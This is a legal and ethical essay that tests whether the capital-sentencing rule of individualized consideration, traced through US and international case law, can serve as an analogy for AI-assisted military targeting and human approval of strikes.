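# Individualized death sentencing as an analogy for AI-assisted targeting

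## A death sentence and an approved strike compared

Courts in the United States may not impose a death sentence automatically when someone is convicted of a particular crime. The Supreme Court struck down a mandatory sentence of this kind in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), and the judge or jury must now weigh the defendant's character, history and acts. This requirement is called individualized consideration, and courts in many other countries have adopted something similar.

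Armed forces also decide in advance that particular people will die, and they increasingly use software to propose targets. A human officer then approves or rejects each one. The human-rights lawyer Christof Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, likens killing by machine to a mandatory death sentence. Others have extended the comparison to people whom a machine has only placed in a category.

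An obvious problem with the analogy is that a convicted murderer is in prison, while an enemy soldier is free and armed. The law of armed conflict (the treaties and customs that govern fighting, which American manuals call the law of war) also lets the other side kill that soldier simply for being a soldier. How much of a rule made for death sentences could apply to military strikes depends a good deal on what happens at each step of the two decisions.

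### A federal capital case

Congress set out the federal procedure in the United States Code's chapter *Death Sentence* (2024); the states have their own procedures. The prosecutor must decide before trial whether the crime justifies death and, if so, file a notice with the court and serve it on the defendant. The notice lists the aggravating factors that the government will try to prove, such as torture of the victim or payment for the killing. A defendant who cannot pay for a defense gets one at public expense. At least one of the lawyers the court appoints for the trial must normally have been admitted to practice in that court for five years and have three years' experience trying felonies there. The lawyers can also ask for money for investigators and experts.

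The trial decides only guilt. A separate hearing on punishment follows, usually before the same jurors, and has two steps, eligibility and selection. In the eligibility step, the jurors decide whether the law allows the defendant to be executed. In a murder case, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant acted with one of four culpable states of mind, which range from an intention to kill to reckless disregard for life during an act of violence. The jurors must also unanimously find at least one aggravating factor from the statute's list. If they find none, the court must impose some other sentence. Nobody who was under 18 at the time of the crime is eligible.

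At the selection stage, jurors decide whether this particular defendant should die. They weigh the aggravating factors against the mitigating evidence, which is any fact about the defendant or the crime that the defense offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. The statute lists seven kinds, including duress and a minor role in the crime, plus a catch-all for anything else in the defendant's "background, record, or character". The burdens favor the defense. It need only show that a mitigating fact is more likely true than not, and any juror who is convinced may count that fact even if the other eleven disagree, but a death sentence must be unanimous. In an instruction written for a U.S. District Court, the judge tells jurors that this last step is a "unique, individualized choice" and that the law does not assume that anyone guilty of premeditated murder should die.

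The case of Louis Jones illustrates individualized sentencing in practice. According to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed the sentence, jurors first found that Jones had intentionally killed Tracie Joy McBride. The government had given notice of seven aggravating factors, and the defense proposed eleven mitigating ones. According to the Justice Department's brief in *Jones v. United States*, at least one juror accepted ten of the eleven, and seven jurors found an additional mitigating factor. The jurors then voted unanimously for death. Individualized consideration guarantees that jurors consider the defendant as a person, but they remain free to show him no mercy.

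On appeal, judges review the entire record and ask whether passion, prejudice or some other arbitrary factor influenced the sentence, and whether the evidence supports the aggravating factor on which it rests. They must give written reasons. If they find an error that was not harmless, they send the case back. The government may not carry out the sentence until the appeals have run out. Jones killed McBride in 1995, the Supreme Court affirmed his sentence in 1999, and he was executed in 2003, so somebody had the power to undo the decision for most of those eight years.

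### A planned strike

The military counterpart appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US services' shared manual for choosing and attacking targets. In *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, Amoussou (2026) reports, based on documents seen by Bloomberg, that the Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 that gives AI a larger part in designating targets. The 2018 edition is therefore a more reliable guide to the basic structure of the process than to current practice.

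A strike starts when somebody nominates a person, a building or a piece of equipment as a target. Staff then open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning notes and legal information about it. Software such as Israel's Lavender or the American Maven Smart System can now do part of this work. Maven runs in every US regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The manual defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary, so analysts record what the function is, how much the enemy depends on it and how exposed it is. They have no reason to record why a man joined up or how he grew up, unless it helps to find him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that "the target's real importance lies in its relationship to other targets", which is close to the opposite of what a judge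 tells a capital jury.

The next step is vetting, in which intelligence agencies check whether the nominated entity is what the nominator thinks it is. Law professor Deborah Pearlstein's *Enhancing Due Process in Targeted Killing* (2013) described vetting under the previous edition as a standard step, with an interagency group voting on each candidate. The Joint Chiefs had made it optional by 2018. A commander can request vetting when the risk of a mistake about the target seems high, but the agencies' answer does not limit the commander's authority to attack. The closest equivalent in a capital case is the trial, which a prosecutor may not skip on the ground that the facts look clear.

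During validation, a board checks the target against the commander's objectives, the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, the orders that define when a force may fire. A military lawyer must be available to advise, and the manual recommends consulting one at every level of command. The lawyer represents the command, and nobody in the process represents the person targeted. Pearlstein quotes a Joint Chiefs instruction whose standard of proof is "reasonable certainty" that the object of the attack is a lawful target. That sounds like a lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, though neither is defined as a numerical probability.

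After staff have matched weapons to targets and estimated the harm to nearby civilians, the commander approves, rejects or amends a draft list of targets. The list may hold more targets than the force can reach in the period, so planners draw a line across it where they expect resources to run out. Unlike a jury of twelve, which decides about one defendant, a commander may decide on many targets in one sitting, based on a briefing. If a strike threatens more harm to civilians than the regional command's limits allow, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

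Before they fire, the attackers confirm the target's identity again. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack. This is the last chance to reverse the decision. The review afterwards mostly concerns effectiveness, including whether the weapon hit, what it damaged, and whether a second attack is worthwhile. Staff also assess harm to civilians, but if they find that the strike killed the wrong person, that finding can only improve later decisions.

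The time this takes varies widely. In what the manual calls deliberate targeting, staff work on known targets ahead of time, and Pearlstein writes of reviews that last days or even months. Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom a US drone killed in Yemen in 2011, had apparently been on target lists for a year or more. Dynamic targeting covers opportunities that arise during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. According to the manual, staff may then know less about the target before they attack.

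AI speeds up the work further. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision, but that AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes this remark and adds that, with Maven, an Army corps did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Cooper's predecessor, Michael Kurilla, described a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, ABC 17 News reported. Many officers work in parallel, so each decision can take longer than that, but the pace helps explain why critics at a Washington hearing doubted that human checking could keep up, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Pentagon's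 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. That phrase doesn't set a minimum time or specify which facts the human must look at.

### Whom an army may attack

Much of what seems missing from the strike is absent because the law of armed conflict does not require it. Under that law, a person's protection depends on their category. Combatants are, roughly, the members of a party's armed forces, and the enemy may attack them at any time, even when they are cooking or asleep. Lawyers call this status-based targeting, because membership alone is enough to make someone a lawful target. Medical personnel and chaplains are exempt, as is anyone *hors de combat* (out of the fight), meaning a soldier who has surrendered, been captured, or been disabled by wounds or sickness.

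Everyone else is a civilian, and nobody may deliberately attack civilians who are not directly participating in hostilities. A farmer who plants a bomb beside a road loses protection while doing it and regains it on stopping. An attack on the farmer is conduct-based because it depends on what the farmer is doing. Fighters in organized non-state armed groups are harder to classify as soldiers or civilians. The United States treats them much like soldiers and attacks them for their membership, but such groups rarely keep membership lists or wear uniforms, and lawyers disagree about how much a person must do for a group before counting as one of its fighters.

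The two kinds of targeting require different evidence. The evidence that someone is a soldier is usually visible when he wears a uniform, but attackers have to infer a suspected member's status in a hidden group from movements, calls and acquaintances, and they may be wrong. Pearlstein, relying on unclassified military accounts, attributes most mistaken strikes to some form of misidentification and far fewer to weapon malfunctions.

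The rule of proportionality requires commanders to weigh the harm an attack is likely to do to civilians against the military advantage, and the harm must not be excessive. The life of a lawful target is not part of that balance, whatever mitigating evidence there is. On the usual reading, human rights law does not require commanders to weigh the target's life either. The right to life forbids "arbitrary" killing, and Heyns accepts that in the conduct of hostilities the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary.

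### Three demands and one suspect

People who object that a strike "treats someone as a data point" may be making any of three complaints, which have different remedies.

One complaint concerns individualized consideration, or what the decision-maker must weigh. In the United States, this requirement comes from the Eighth Amendment, the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments. Another complaint concerns how the decision-maker must proceed. The Constitution requires procedural due process before the government takes life, liberty or property, which typically means notice of the case, a chance to answer it and a neutral person to decide. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), most of the justices held that an American whom the military was detaining as an enemy fighter must have these things, but only after capture and not in the middle of a battle. The remaining complaint concerns proof.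 Individualized evidence bears on what this person did or is, rather than how common something is in a group the person belongs to.

Suppose that an intelligence service suspects a truck driver, Anton, of carrying rockets to launch sites for an armed group.

An officer spends a week studying the life of Anton, a driver. The officer learns that Anton is nineteen, supports two younger sisters and has never been in trouble, weighs all of this carefully, and approves a strike. The only reason to think Anton carries rockets is that most drivers who use his depot do. Anton is told nothing before the missile arrives. He has had individualized consideration but no due process, and the officer has no individualized evidence that Anton carries rockets, which is the one point that matters.

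Now change the story. Police arrest Anton, a prosecutor gives him the charges in writing, and his lawyer argues before an independent judge, who listens to his denial. The whole of the prosecution's case is the same fact about the depot. The judge convicts, and a statute makes death automatic. Anton has had notice, a hearing and a neutral decision-maker. An American appeals court would almost certainly throw out both the conviction and the sentence, but it could not complain that nobody had heard him. (American courts also derive the criminal standard of proof from the due process clause, which is one reason why these complaints run together so easily.)

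In a last version, a camera films Anton loading rockets, and he is heard arranging the delivery on an intercepted call. An officer reviews both and approves an attack on the truck while Anton drives it to the launch site. The evidence is specific to Anton, but he has had no notice, and nobody has asked anything about him beyond the rockets. In an armed conflict this killing may well be lawful, because he is taking a direct part in hostilities.

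The defendants in *Woodson* had a full trial on evidence of their own acts, which none of these Antons has, and the Supreme Court still found their sentences unconstitutional. Better proof and more procedure therefore cannot satisfy the capital rule by themselves. This also counts against critics of AI targeting. If the trouble with a machine's score is that it reflects how people like Anton usually behave, a better sensor might fix it without drawing on death-penalty law at all.

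### What an argument from analogy must show

An argument from analogy applies a verdict about one case to another. It works only if the two cases share a feature, that feature supports the verdict in the first case, and no difference between the cases prevents it from supporting the same verdict in the second. A surgeon and a mugger both cut people with knives, but that similarity is not enough to justify judging them alike.

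Pearlstein observes that the death penalty is the only other case in which the state deliberately arranges someone's death in advance. Both a planned strike and an execution allow time to deliberate, and therefore time for procedures that can catch mistakes. Unlike a prisoner, however, a target who is warned can flee, which may undermine the argument for more procedure. Pearlstein replies that some targets, including Osama bin Laden and al-Awlaki, already knew that the United States was hunting them. This reply is reasonable for famous targets but weaker for an obscure driver. Even where it succeeds, it supports only more procedure and gives a commander no reason to consider personal history such as al-Awlaki's childhood.

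Anyone who argues from the mandatory death sentence needs a different kind of reason, one that explains what is wrong with killing a person whom the decision-maker has considered only as a member of a class. Many differences between the two settings are irrelevant, such as whether the state uses a needle or a missile. Custody is harder to dismiss. If jurors must weigh a defendant's life because the state has already disarmed him and is now choosing how much to punish him, that reason does not apply to a man who is still fighting. But the reason may instead be that no one should die without another human being having thought about him in particular, in which case it applies to the fighter as much as to the prisoner.

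## What capital courts must consider about the person

The American rule that a court must consider the individual grew out of a complaint that jurors had too much freedom. Until 1972, a jury that convicted someone of a capital crime could usually choose between death and prison without guidance. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Furman v. Georgia*. Five justices voted to set aside the death sentences, and each wrote separately. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who had dissented, later summarized their reasons in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978). Two of the five thought the death penalty unconstitutional in every case. William Douglas thought that unguided discretion invited discrimination. Potter Stewart thought that juries were imposing death "wantonly" and "freakishly". Byron White thought that they imposed it so rarely that no one could see what distinguished the few cases that ended in a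 death sentence from the many that did not.

*Furman* invalidated most of the country's death-penalty laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Capital Punishment*, but the five opinions gave legislators no agreed model for new ones. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregg v. Georgia* reports that Congress and at least 35 states had written replacements within four years. The states guessed differently about what the justices wanted. Some kept the jury's choice but added standards for making it, an approach known as guided discretion. Others took discretion itself to be the problem and abolished it by making death the automatic sentence on conviction.

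In July 1976 the Court ruled on five of the new laws on a single day. Four justices would have upheld all of them and two would have upheld none, so the result in each case depended on Stewart, Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens. They approved guided discretion in Georgia, Florida and Texas and rejected mandatory death sentences in North Carolina and Louisiana. Georgia's jurors had to find at least one of ten listed aggravating circumstances before they could choose death, and they could consider anything in mitigation. Texas jurors answered three questions, one of which was whether the defendant would probably commit more violence. The three justices upheld the Texas law only because the state's courts had read that question broadly enough to allow any mitigating evidence the defendant had.

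### The gunman and the lookout

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) arose from the robbery of a convenience store. According to the prosecution's witnesses, James Woodson had been drinking heavily that day when Luby Waxton came to his trailer and, to make him sober up and come along, hit him in the face and threatened to kill him. Waxton carried a small pistol, and a third man, Leonard Tucker, handed Woodson a rifle. Woodson stayed in the car as a lookout with the fourth man, Johnnie Lee Carroll. Inside the store, Waxton asked the cashier for cigarettes and shot her dead at point-blank range. A customer was seriously wounded.

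Tucker, who had carried the money out, and Carroll pleaded guilty to lesser offenses and testified for the prosecution. Tucker was sentenced to 20 to 30 years in prison. Waxton asked for the same deal, but the prosecutor refused. Woodson would not consider any plea, because he said that Waxton had forced him to take part. The jury convicted Woodson and Waxton of first-degree murder, for which the statute required a death sentence. Woodson, who had stayed in the car, therefore received the same sentence as Waxton, who had allegedly fired the shots. Woodson's account of the threats had failed as a defense to the charge, and North Carolina law did not let him offer it as a reason for a lesser sentence.

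Five justices set both sentences aside. William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall did so because they opposed every death sentence. Later courts follow the reasoning of the plurality, the largest group on the winning side to agree on its reasons. Its members, Stewart, Powell and Stevens, gave three grounds.

The plurality began with the history of mandatory death sentences. Every state had them for some crimes when the country adopted the Eighth Amendment in 1791, but jurors disliked them almost from the outset, and some refused to convict people who were plainly guilty. Pennsylvania responded in 1794 by dividing murder into degrees and reserving death for the first, but jurors still resisted convicting. Tennessee gave juries a choice of sentence in 1838, and by 1963 every remaining jurisdiction had followed. In Washington, D.C., one of the last to change, juries convicted in only 12 of 60 first-degree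 murder trials between mid-1953 and early 1960. The plurality concluded that Americans had rejected automatic death sentences as too harsh and too rigid.

William Rehnquist, dissenting, pointed out that convictions must be unanimous, so a single stubborn juror could explain many of these failures to convict. He added that some supporters of giving juries a choice had wanted more convictions rather than more mercy, and that ten states had gone back to mandatory sentences after *Furman*. The plurality replied that acquittals must be unanimous too, and that courts had regularly kept people with moral objections to the death penalty off these juries. This exchange concerned what Americans would accept as criminal punishment, so it is little help in judging killing outside a courtroom.

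The plurality next objected that North Carolina had only "papered over" the discretion that *Furman* condemned. A juror who thought the defendant should live could still vote against a murder conviction, with no standards to guide the vote and no judicial review of it. Louisiana's law came close to inviting such votes by requiring judges to tell jurors about the alternative verdicts even when no evidence supported them. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that law on the same day, in the case of Stanislaus Roberts.

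The last ground gave rise to individualized consideration. North Carolina did not allow consideration of the convicted person's character and record or the circumstances of the crime. The plurality wrote that this treated people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass" instead of as unique human beings. The three justices regarded tailoring lesser punishments to the offender as only enlightened policy, but they thought the Constitution required it for death sentences because death differs from life in prison more than a hundred-year term differs from a term of a year or two.

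The plurality did not decide whether death was too severe a sentence for Woodson. It also set aside Waxton's sentence, although North Carolina's highest court had called the evidence against him overwhelming and had seen no extenuating circumstances. Whoever sentenced Waxton had to be free to look for a reason to spare him, even if there was none.

### Could a narrower category work?

First-degree murder in North Carolina covered everything from poisoning to a killing during a burglary, so it could be argued after *Woodson* that the legislators had simply defined the category badly. The plurality expressly left open whether a mandatory death sentence might be constitutional for an extremely narrow category. Over the next eleven years, the Court considered mandatory death sentences for several better-defined categories and rejected each one.

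The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roberts v. Louisiana* (1977), Harry Roberts, had killed a police officer on duty. (An earlier case of the same name concerned Stanislaus Roberts.) The majority agreed that officers deserve special protection. The number killed in the line of duty had risen from 57 in 1966 to 129 in 1975. But the majority noted that an officer's killer might be very young, have no previous convictions, be drunk or severely disturbed, or reasonably believe that he had a moral justification. Rehnquist objected that a police killer had no better claim to individual treatment than any other murderer, while society had a much stronger interest in a mandatory death penalty. That may be so, but society's interest in protecting officers doesn't show whether any of those circumstances apply to a particular defendant.

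Ohio had tried something in between. Its law made death automatic for certain murders unless the judge found that the victim had helped to bring the crime about, that the defendant had acted under duress or strong provocation, or that a mental disorder was the main cause. According to the prosecution, Sandra Lockett, who was 21, waited in a car while others robbed a pawnshop. Nobody had planned to kill the pawnbroker, but he grabbed the gun and it went off with Al Parker's finger on the trigger. Parker made a deal with the prosecutor that ruled out a death sentence. Nathan Dew, another of the robbers, avoided a death sentence because Ohio's list of exceptions covered his mental deficiency. The list did not include Lockett's age, her lesser part in the killing, or a psychologist's favorable view of her chances of reform. The trial judge said that he had no alternative but to sentence her to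 death, whether he liked the law or not.

In *Lockett*, Burger wrote for four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that a sentencer must be free to treat as mitigating "any aspect of a defendant's character or record" and any circumstance of the offense that the defendant puts forward. Judges could still exclude evidence irrelevant to those subjects.

In *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court adopted this rule and applied it to judges as well as legislators. Monty Lee Eddings was 16 when he shot a highway patrolman who had signalled him to pull over. Witnesses testified that his father beat him and that his emotional development was several years behind his age. Oklahoma's statute allowed evidence of any mitigating circumstance. The trial judge gave serious weight to Eddings's youth but believed the law forbade him to consider the boy's violent background. The state's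 appeals court agreed, reasoning that Eddings had known right from wrong.

Powell's majority opinion vacated the sentence, holding that a judge may give a brutal childhood little weight but may not refuse to consider it. Powell wrote that treating people alike by ignoring their differences produces "a false consistency". The rule therefore covers a decision-maker who has the legal power to consider a fact but wrongly believes the law forbids it, which is a different failing from North Carolina's.

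The U.S. Supreme Court considered the narrowest category in *Sumner v. Shuman* (1987). Raymond Shuman was serving life without parole in Nevada when he killed another prisoner by burning him with a flammable liquid, apparently after a fight about opening a window. Nevada's legislature had made the death penalty mandatory for anyone who committed murder while serving such a sentence. It stated in the law's preamble that it wanted to prevent arbitrary executions. The category described both the offender and the offense, and it seemed to leave little to say in the offender's favor.

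Harry Blackmun had voted to uphold the mandatory death sentences in both *Woodson* and the police case, but he now wrote the opinion for six justices who struck one down. He observed that the verdict established only that Shuman had committed a murder in prison and had earlier committed a crime that earned him life without parole. Either fact is weak evidence of a man's character. Nevada law at the time also allowed life without parole for kidnapping and rape. Shuman's earlier conviction was for a roadside robbery in which, according to both men's confessions, his partner shot a truck driver while Shuman stayed in the car. The partner had also received life without parole, but by 1987 he was out on parole.

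Blackmun also looked at the only two other prisoners in the country who still seemed to be under a mandatory death sentence, both in Alabama. One of them, Johnny Harris, was serving life for robbery and rape when inmates killed a guard during an uprising. Harris said he joined in because he feared for his life. The man witnesses identified as the ringleader got 31 years. Nevada's prison rules distinguished more among murders than its criminal law did. An inmate who killed another inmate typically faced three, four or five years of segregation, depending on mitigating and aggravating factors.

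Nevada argued that only a mandatory death sentence could deter or punish a man already serving life. Blackmun answered that jurors could still choose death for such a man, and that the prison could hold him under tighter conditions or take away privileges.

White dissented with two others. He thought legislators were entitled to decide that no mitigating evidence could ever outweigh a murder by someone already serving life for murder. That would be a serious argument if a legislature could define a category so narrowly that every member deserved the same sentence. But Nevada's category was broader than White described, because it included people serving life for other crimes. Even White's version would have included Shuman, who had not fired the gun in 1958. If a legislature narrowed the category further, perhaps to people who have deliberately killed twice with their own hands, the statute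 would still leave out the killer's age, any threats against him and any provocation. If the legislature added all of those to the definition, the trial would cover the same kind of evidence as a sentencing hearing.

### Categories that exempt people

Capital law nevertheless relies on categories, and the Constitution requires it to. Of the two steps in a federal sentencing hearing, eligibility reflects *Furman* and selection reflects *Woodson*. In *Zant v. Stephens* (1983), a Georgia case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that an aggravating circumstance identifies which convicted murderers may be executed and need not guide the jury any further.

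In *Tuilaepa v. California* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court said that judges can review a finding that a defendant is eligible for the death penalty because it answers a question of fact. The Court also acknowledged that the aims of the eligibility step, which is meant to make death sentences more consistent, and the selection step, which lets jurors treat similar crimes differently, can be in some tension. Some justices have doubted that both aims can be achieved at once.

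Belonging to an eligible category is thus necessary for a death sentence but never sufficient. Other categories rule out a death sentence whatever the person's individual circumstances. Sikkenga's introduction to *Gregg v. Georgia* lists several groups that the Court has exempted since that case. *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) exempted people with intellectual disabilities, and *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) exempted anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime. Other decisions exempted people convicted of rape, including the rape of a child. A prosecutor cannot overcome the age exemption by arguing that a particular 17-year-old was unusually mature and cruel. Eddings's youth was one factor for a judge to weigh in 1982, but after 2005 it would have ruled out a death sentence.

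These exemptions are as crude as any mandatory sentence. Someone who kills a day before turning 18 cannot be sentenced to death, however terrible the crime. Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinion in *Roper*, acknowledged that some people mature before 18 and some adults never do, but he thought a line had to be drawn.

The Court can tolerate a rough line for exemptions because the mistakes are less serious. An exemption that is too broad leaves somebody who arguably deserved death in prison for life, whereas a mandatory death sentence that is too broad kills somebody who did not deserve to die. The risk that Burger called unacceptable in *Lockett* was only that of executing a person despite reasons for a lesser penalty. People outside an exemption can also still argue for their lives. Officials can apply an exemption badly, as Florida did with the strict IQ cut-off that the Court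 rejected in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), but that cut-off protected too few people rather than too many.

American capital law therefore generally allows courts to treat a person as a member of a class, but not to sentence him to death for that membership alone. The law of armed conflict also exempts people by category, and differs from capital law only in allowing combatants to be killed because they are combatants.

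### The rule outside the United States

Courts elsewhere reached the same rule without a history of rebellious juries. Alston (2007), then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, traced how they did so in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Much of the reasoning comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that forbids the arbitrary taking of life and allows the death penalty only for the "most serious crimes". The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, hears complaints under the treaty.

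The Committee at first asked only whether a country had defined the crime narrowly enough. In *Lubuto v. Zambia* (1995), the law made the death sentence mandatory for robbery with a firearm, even if nobody was hurt. The Committee objected that the law covered crimes that were not among the most serious. As Alston reads the decision, Zambia could have fixed the problem by defining the crime more narrowly.

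The Committee ruled out that option in *Thompson v. St Vincent* (2000). St Vincent reserved its automatic death sentence for intentional acts of violence that killed someone, and it would be hard to define a more serious crime. The Committee still found the sentence arbitrary, because the court could not consider Thompson's personal circumstances or those of his offense. It later ruled the same way in *Kennedy v. Trinidad and Tobago*, where the law also covered people who had used violence during another crime and killed someone inadvertently. Alston concludes that legal definitions will inevitably cover too many people, however carefully legislators write them.

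Governments have offered two defenses of mandatory death sentences. One is that a well-defined crime already includes every fact that matters, so the court weighs the individual case at trial. Alston replies that under human rights law, some facts that have no bearing on guilt are relevant to the sentence. The other defense is that a condemned prisoner can ask for a pardon, but Alston insists that a judge must do the weighing. He also says the rule demands little, since a country may still sentence most people convicted of the worst murders to death, so long as a judge could find that a particular defendant should live.

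India's Supreme Court considered almost the same situation as Shuman's four years before the U.S. Supreme Court did. In *Mithu v. Punjab* (1983), it struck down a law that made the death penalty mandatory for anyone who committed murder while serving a life sentence. The court said that fixing the right sentence in advance for every such case was "beyond even the present human ability". A legislature that tried would force judges to ignore the facts of the case before them.

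The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, put more weight on dignity. In *Reyes v. The Queen* (2002), it considered a Belize law that made the death sentence automatic for murder by shooting. The judges held that the law denied an offender's basic humanity by giving him no chance to argue that death would be excessive in his case.

Kenya's Supreme Court ended the mandatory death sentence for murder in *Muruatetu v. Republic* (2017), and in 2021 it clarified that the ruling did not extend to other crimes. In *Rajabu v. Tanzania* (2019), the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Tanzania's mandatory death sentence for murder violated the right to life because it left the judge no discretion. The African Court has ruled the same way in later Tanzanian cases.

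The rule may also bind countries that have accepted no relevant treaty, but this is less certain. In *The customary prohibition of the mandatory death penalty in international law*, Peng (2026) argues that it binds them under customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. The institutions that interpret human rights treaties firmly support Peng's view. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said as early as 1983 that courts must consider the individual defendant, and the Human Rights Committee now describes a death sentence as arbitrary if the court had no discretion in imposing it.

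Recent politics has moved the other way. Peng mentions a 2023 Israeli plan for mandatory death sentences in terrorism cases and a 2025 executive order directing the US Attorney General to seek death for every federal capital crime that involves the murder of a law-enforcement officer or is committed by someone in the country illegally. The order governs what prosecutors seek, and jurors can still refuse. A Florida law from the same year goes further by mandating death for unauthorized immigrants who commit capital crimes, which is very hard to reconcile with *Shuman*. Such measures suggest that courts agree on the question more than governments do, but they do not disprove a customary rule, since states often break rules they accept.

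These decisions are also hard to apply to a battlefield, because there the law of armed conflict determines what counts as "arbitrary". Alston quotes the International Court of Justice to that effect, but maintains that human rights law continues to apply alongside the law of armed conflict. Even so, the Committee's finding in *Thompson* cannot show on its own that killing a soldier by category is arbitrary too.

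### Why the rule exists

Judges have given three reasons for individualized consideration, often together, and some apply better than others outside a courtroom.

The plurality in *Woodson* and the judges in *Reyes* both appealed to respect for the person. On this view, a mandatory death sentence wrongs even a man like Waxton, who might well have received death anyway, because nobody considered whether he should. If officials owe this respect to anyone they deliberately kill, the duty would extend well beyond courts. But American judges do not apply the principle to punishment in general. Burger accepted in *Lockett* that legislators may decide how much discretion to allow in noncapital cases, even though an automatic twenty-year sentence also ignores the individual. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) extended part of the rule to juveniles facing life without parole, but an adult can still receive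 that sentence automatically. Respect for the person therefore cannot fully explain the rule, and the rest of the explanation must lie in the special character of death.

Burger pointed out that officials can modify a prison sentence through parole and other means, but can do nothing to correct an execution. Because death is irreversible, the *Woodson* plurality demanded greater reliability in deciding whether it was the right punishment, since the jury had already settled guilt. A missile strike is just as final, so it also requires care. But the commander must decide whether the person is a lawful target under the law of armed conflict, and an officer could answer that question very reliably while knowing nothing about the person's childhood.

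The argument from death's finality also applies differently when the person is not in custody. The justices don't give custody as a reason for the rule in any of these opinions, but they had no occasion to discuss it because every defendant was a prisoner. In *Shuman*, Blackmun could dismiss Nevada's fears partly because the prison had other ways to control a man whom jurors spared. An army has such options with an enemy only after it captures him, and the law of war gives prisoners of war who face a death sentence their own protections.

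The remaining reason is that legislators cannot foresee every case. This reason appears throughout the American decisions after *Woodson*, and it was the main argument in *Mithu* and in Alston's report. It assumes that the category is a proxy. A murder conviction is a rough sign that a person deserves to die, and a court has to check because the sign is sometimes misleading. A soldier's uniform is not a sign of what he deserves, so a commander who attacks him for being a soldier has not overlooked any legally relevant fact about desert.

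Software that flagged every driver at Anton's depot would work more like the murder conviction, because using the depot is only a rough sign of carrying rockets. The courts' point about over-broad categories applies directly to those drivers. But the drivers need the officer to check whether they are carrying rockets, whereas a capital defendant who has had a fair trial has already had the equivalent check.

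## Does individualized sentencing make executions less arbitrary?

Anyone who proposes the capital rule as a model for military targeting assumes that it does some good in court. American judges have disagreed about that for decades, partly because they use the word "arbitrary" for two faults. A death sentence may be arbitrary because other people who committed the same crime went to prison, the complaint in *Furman*, or because the sentencer ignored something important about the defendant, the complaint in *Woodson*. A legislature can remove the inconsistency by making death the mandatory sentence for murder, but then sentencers can't consider defendants as individuals. If it lets jurors consider everything about a defendant, similar murderers will receive different sentences.

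### The charge of contradiction

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote a separate opinion about this conflict in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Walton v. Arizona* (1990). An Arizona judge had sentenced Jeffrey Walton to death after finding that he killed for money and in an "especially heinous, cruel or depraved" way. Walton argued that the quoted words were so vague that they gave the judge too much freedom to choose death. He also objected that Arizona made it too hard for the judge to choose prison by requiring defendants to prove their mitigating evidence. Five justices, including Scalia, rejected both arguments.

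The Court required states to give jurors standards for imposing death but forbade them to limit the reasons for refusing it. Scalia thought these demands were incompatible, because a sentencer chooses between death and prison, and any freedom to choose one is also freedom to choose the other. A state could not define what counted as mitigating. A defendant could ask for mercy because of a deprived childhood or a spoiled one, and each juror could act on reasons that made no sense to the other eleven. The Court had approved Florida's and Texas's laws in 1976, but it ruled against Florida in 1987 and Texas in 1989 for confining sentencers to the listed factors. Scalia said he would never again vote to uphold a claim that a law gave the sentencer too little discretion.

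He believed that the Constitution allowed mandatory death sentences for crimes that states had traditionally punished with death, but his main complaint was narrower. He accepted that somebody would examine each case, but wanted legislatures to be able to decide in advance which facts that person should look for. A board that validates military targets works roughly this way, because it examines each target but asks only a fixed set of questions.

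The usual answer to Scalia is that standards determine which defendants are eligible for death, and jurors use their discretion to select among them. Scalia replied that this describes the arrangement without justifying it. He argued that a legislature could just as well list the mitigating facts, call every defendant with at least one of them a member of a "class of mercy eligibles", and let jurors choose among those defendants on any aggravating grounds they liked. In a later opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Buchanan v. Angelone*, he called the boundary between eligibility and selection "an arbitrary line in the sand".

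Stevens had a better answer in *Walton*. He borrowed the Georgia Supreme Court's image of a pyramid that contains every homicide, with the few worst murders at the top. He argued that the risk of arbitrary sentences depends on how many people are eligible for the death penalty. Before *Furman*, Georgia made nearly everyone convicted of forcible rape, armed robbery, kidnapping or first-degree murder eligible, which left jurors plenty of room to decide on grounds such as race. If jurors can show mercy only in the few cases at the top, they can create much less inconsistency, whatever their reasons. This seems enough to show that the two requirements are logically compatible. But it helps defendants only if legislatures confine eligibility to the top of the pyramid, and Scalia pointed out that the Court had never said how narrow the group must be.

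Brennan replied to Scalia that the two requirements serve different purposes, individualized consideration to protect human dignity and guided discretion to prevent irrational punishment. If he is right, nobody should expect individualized consideration to make sentences more consistent.

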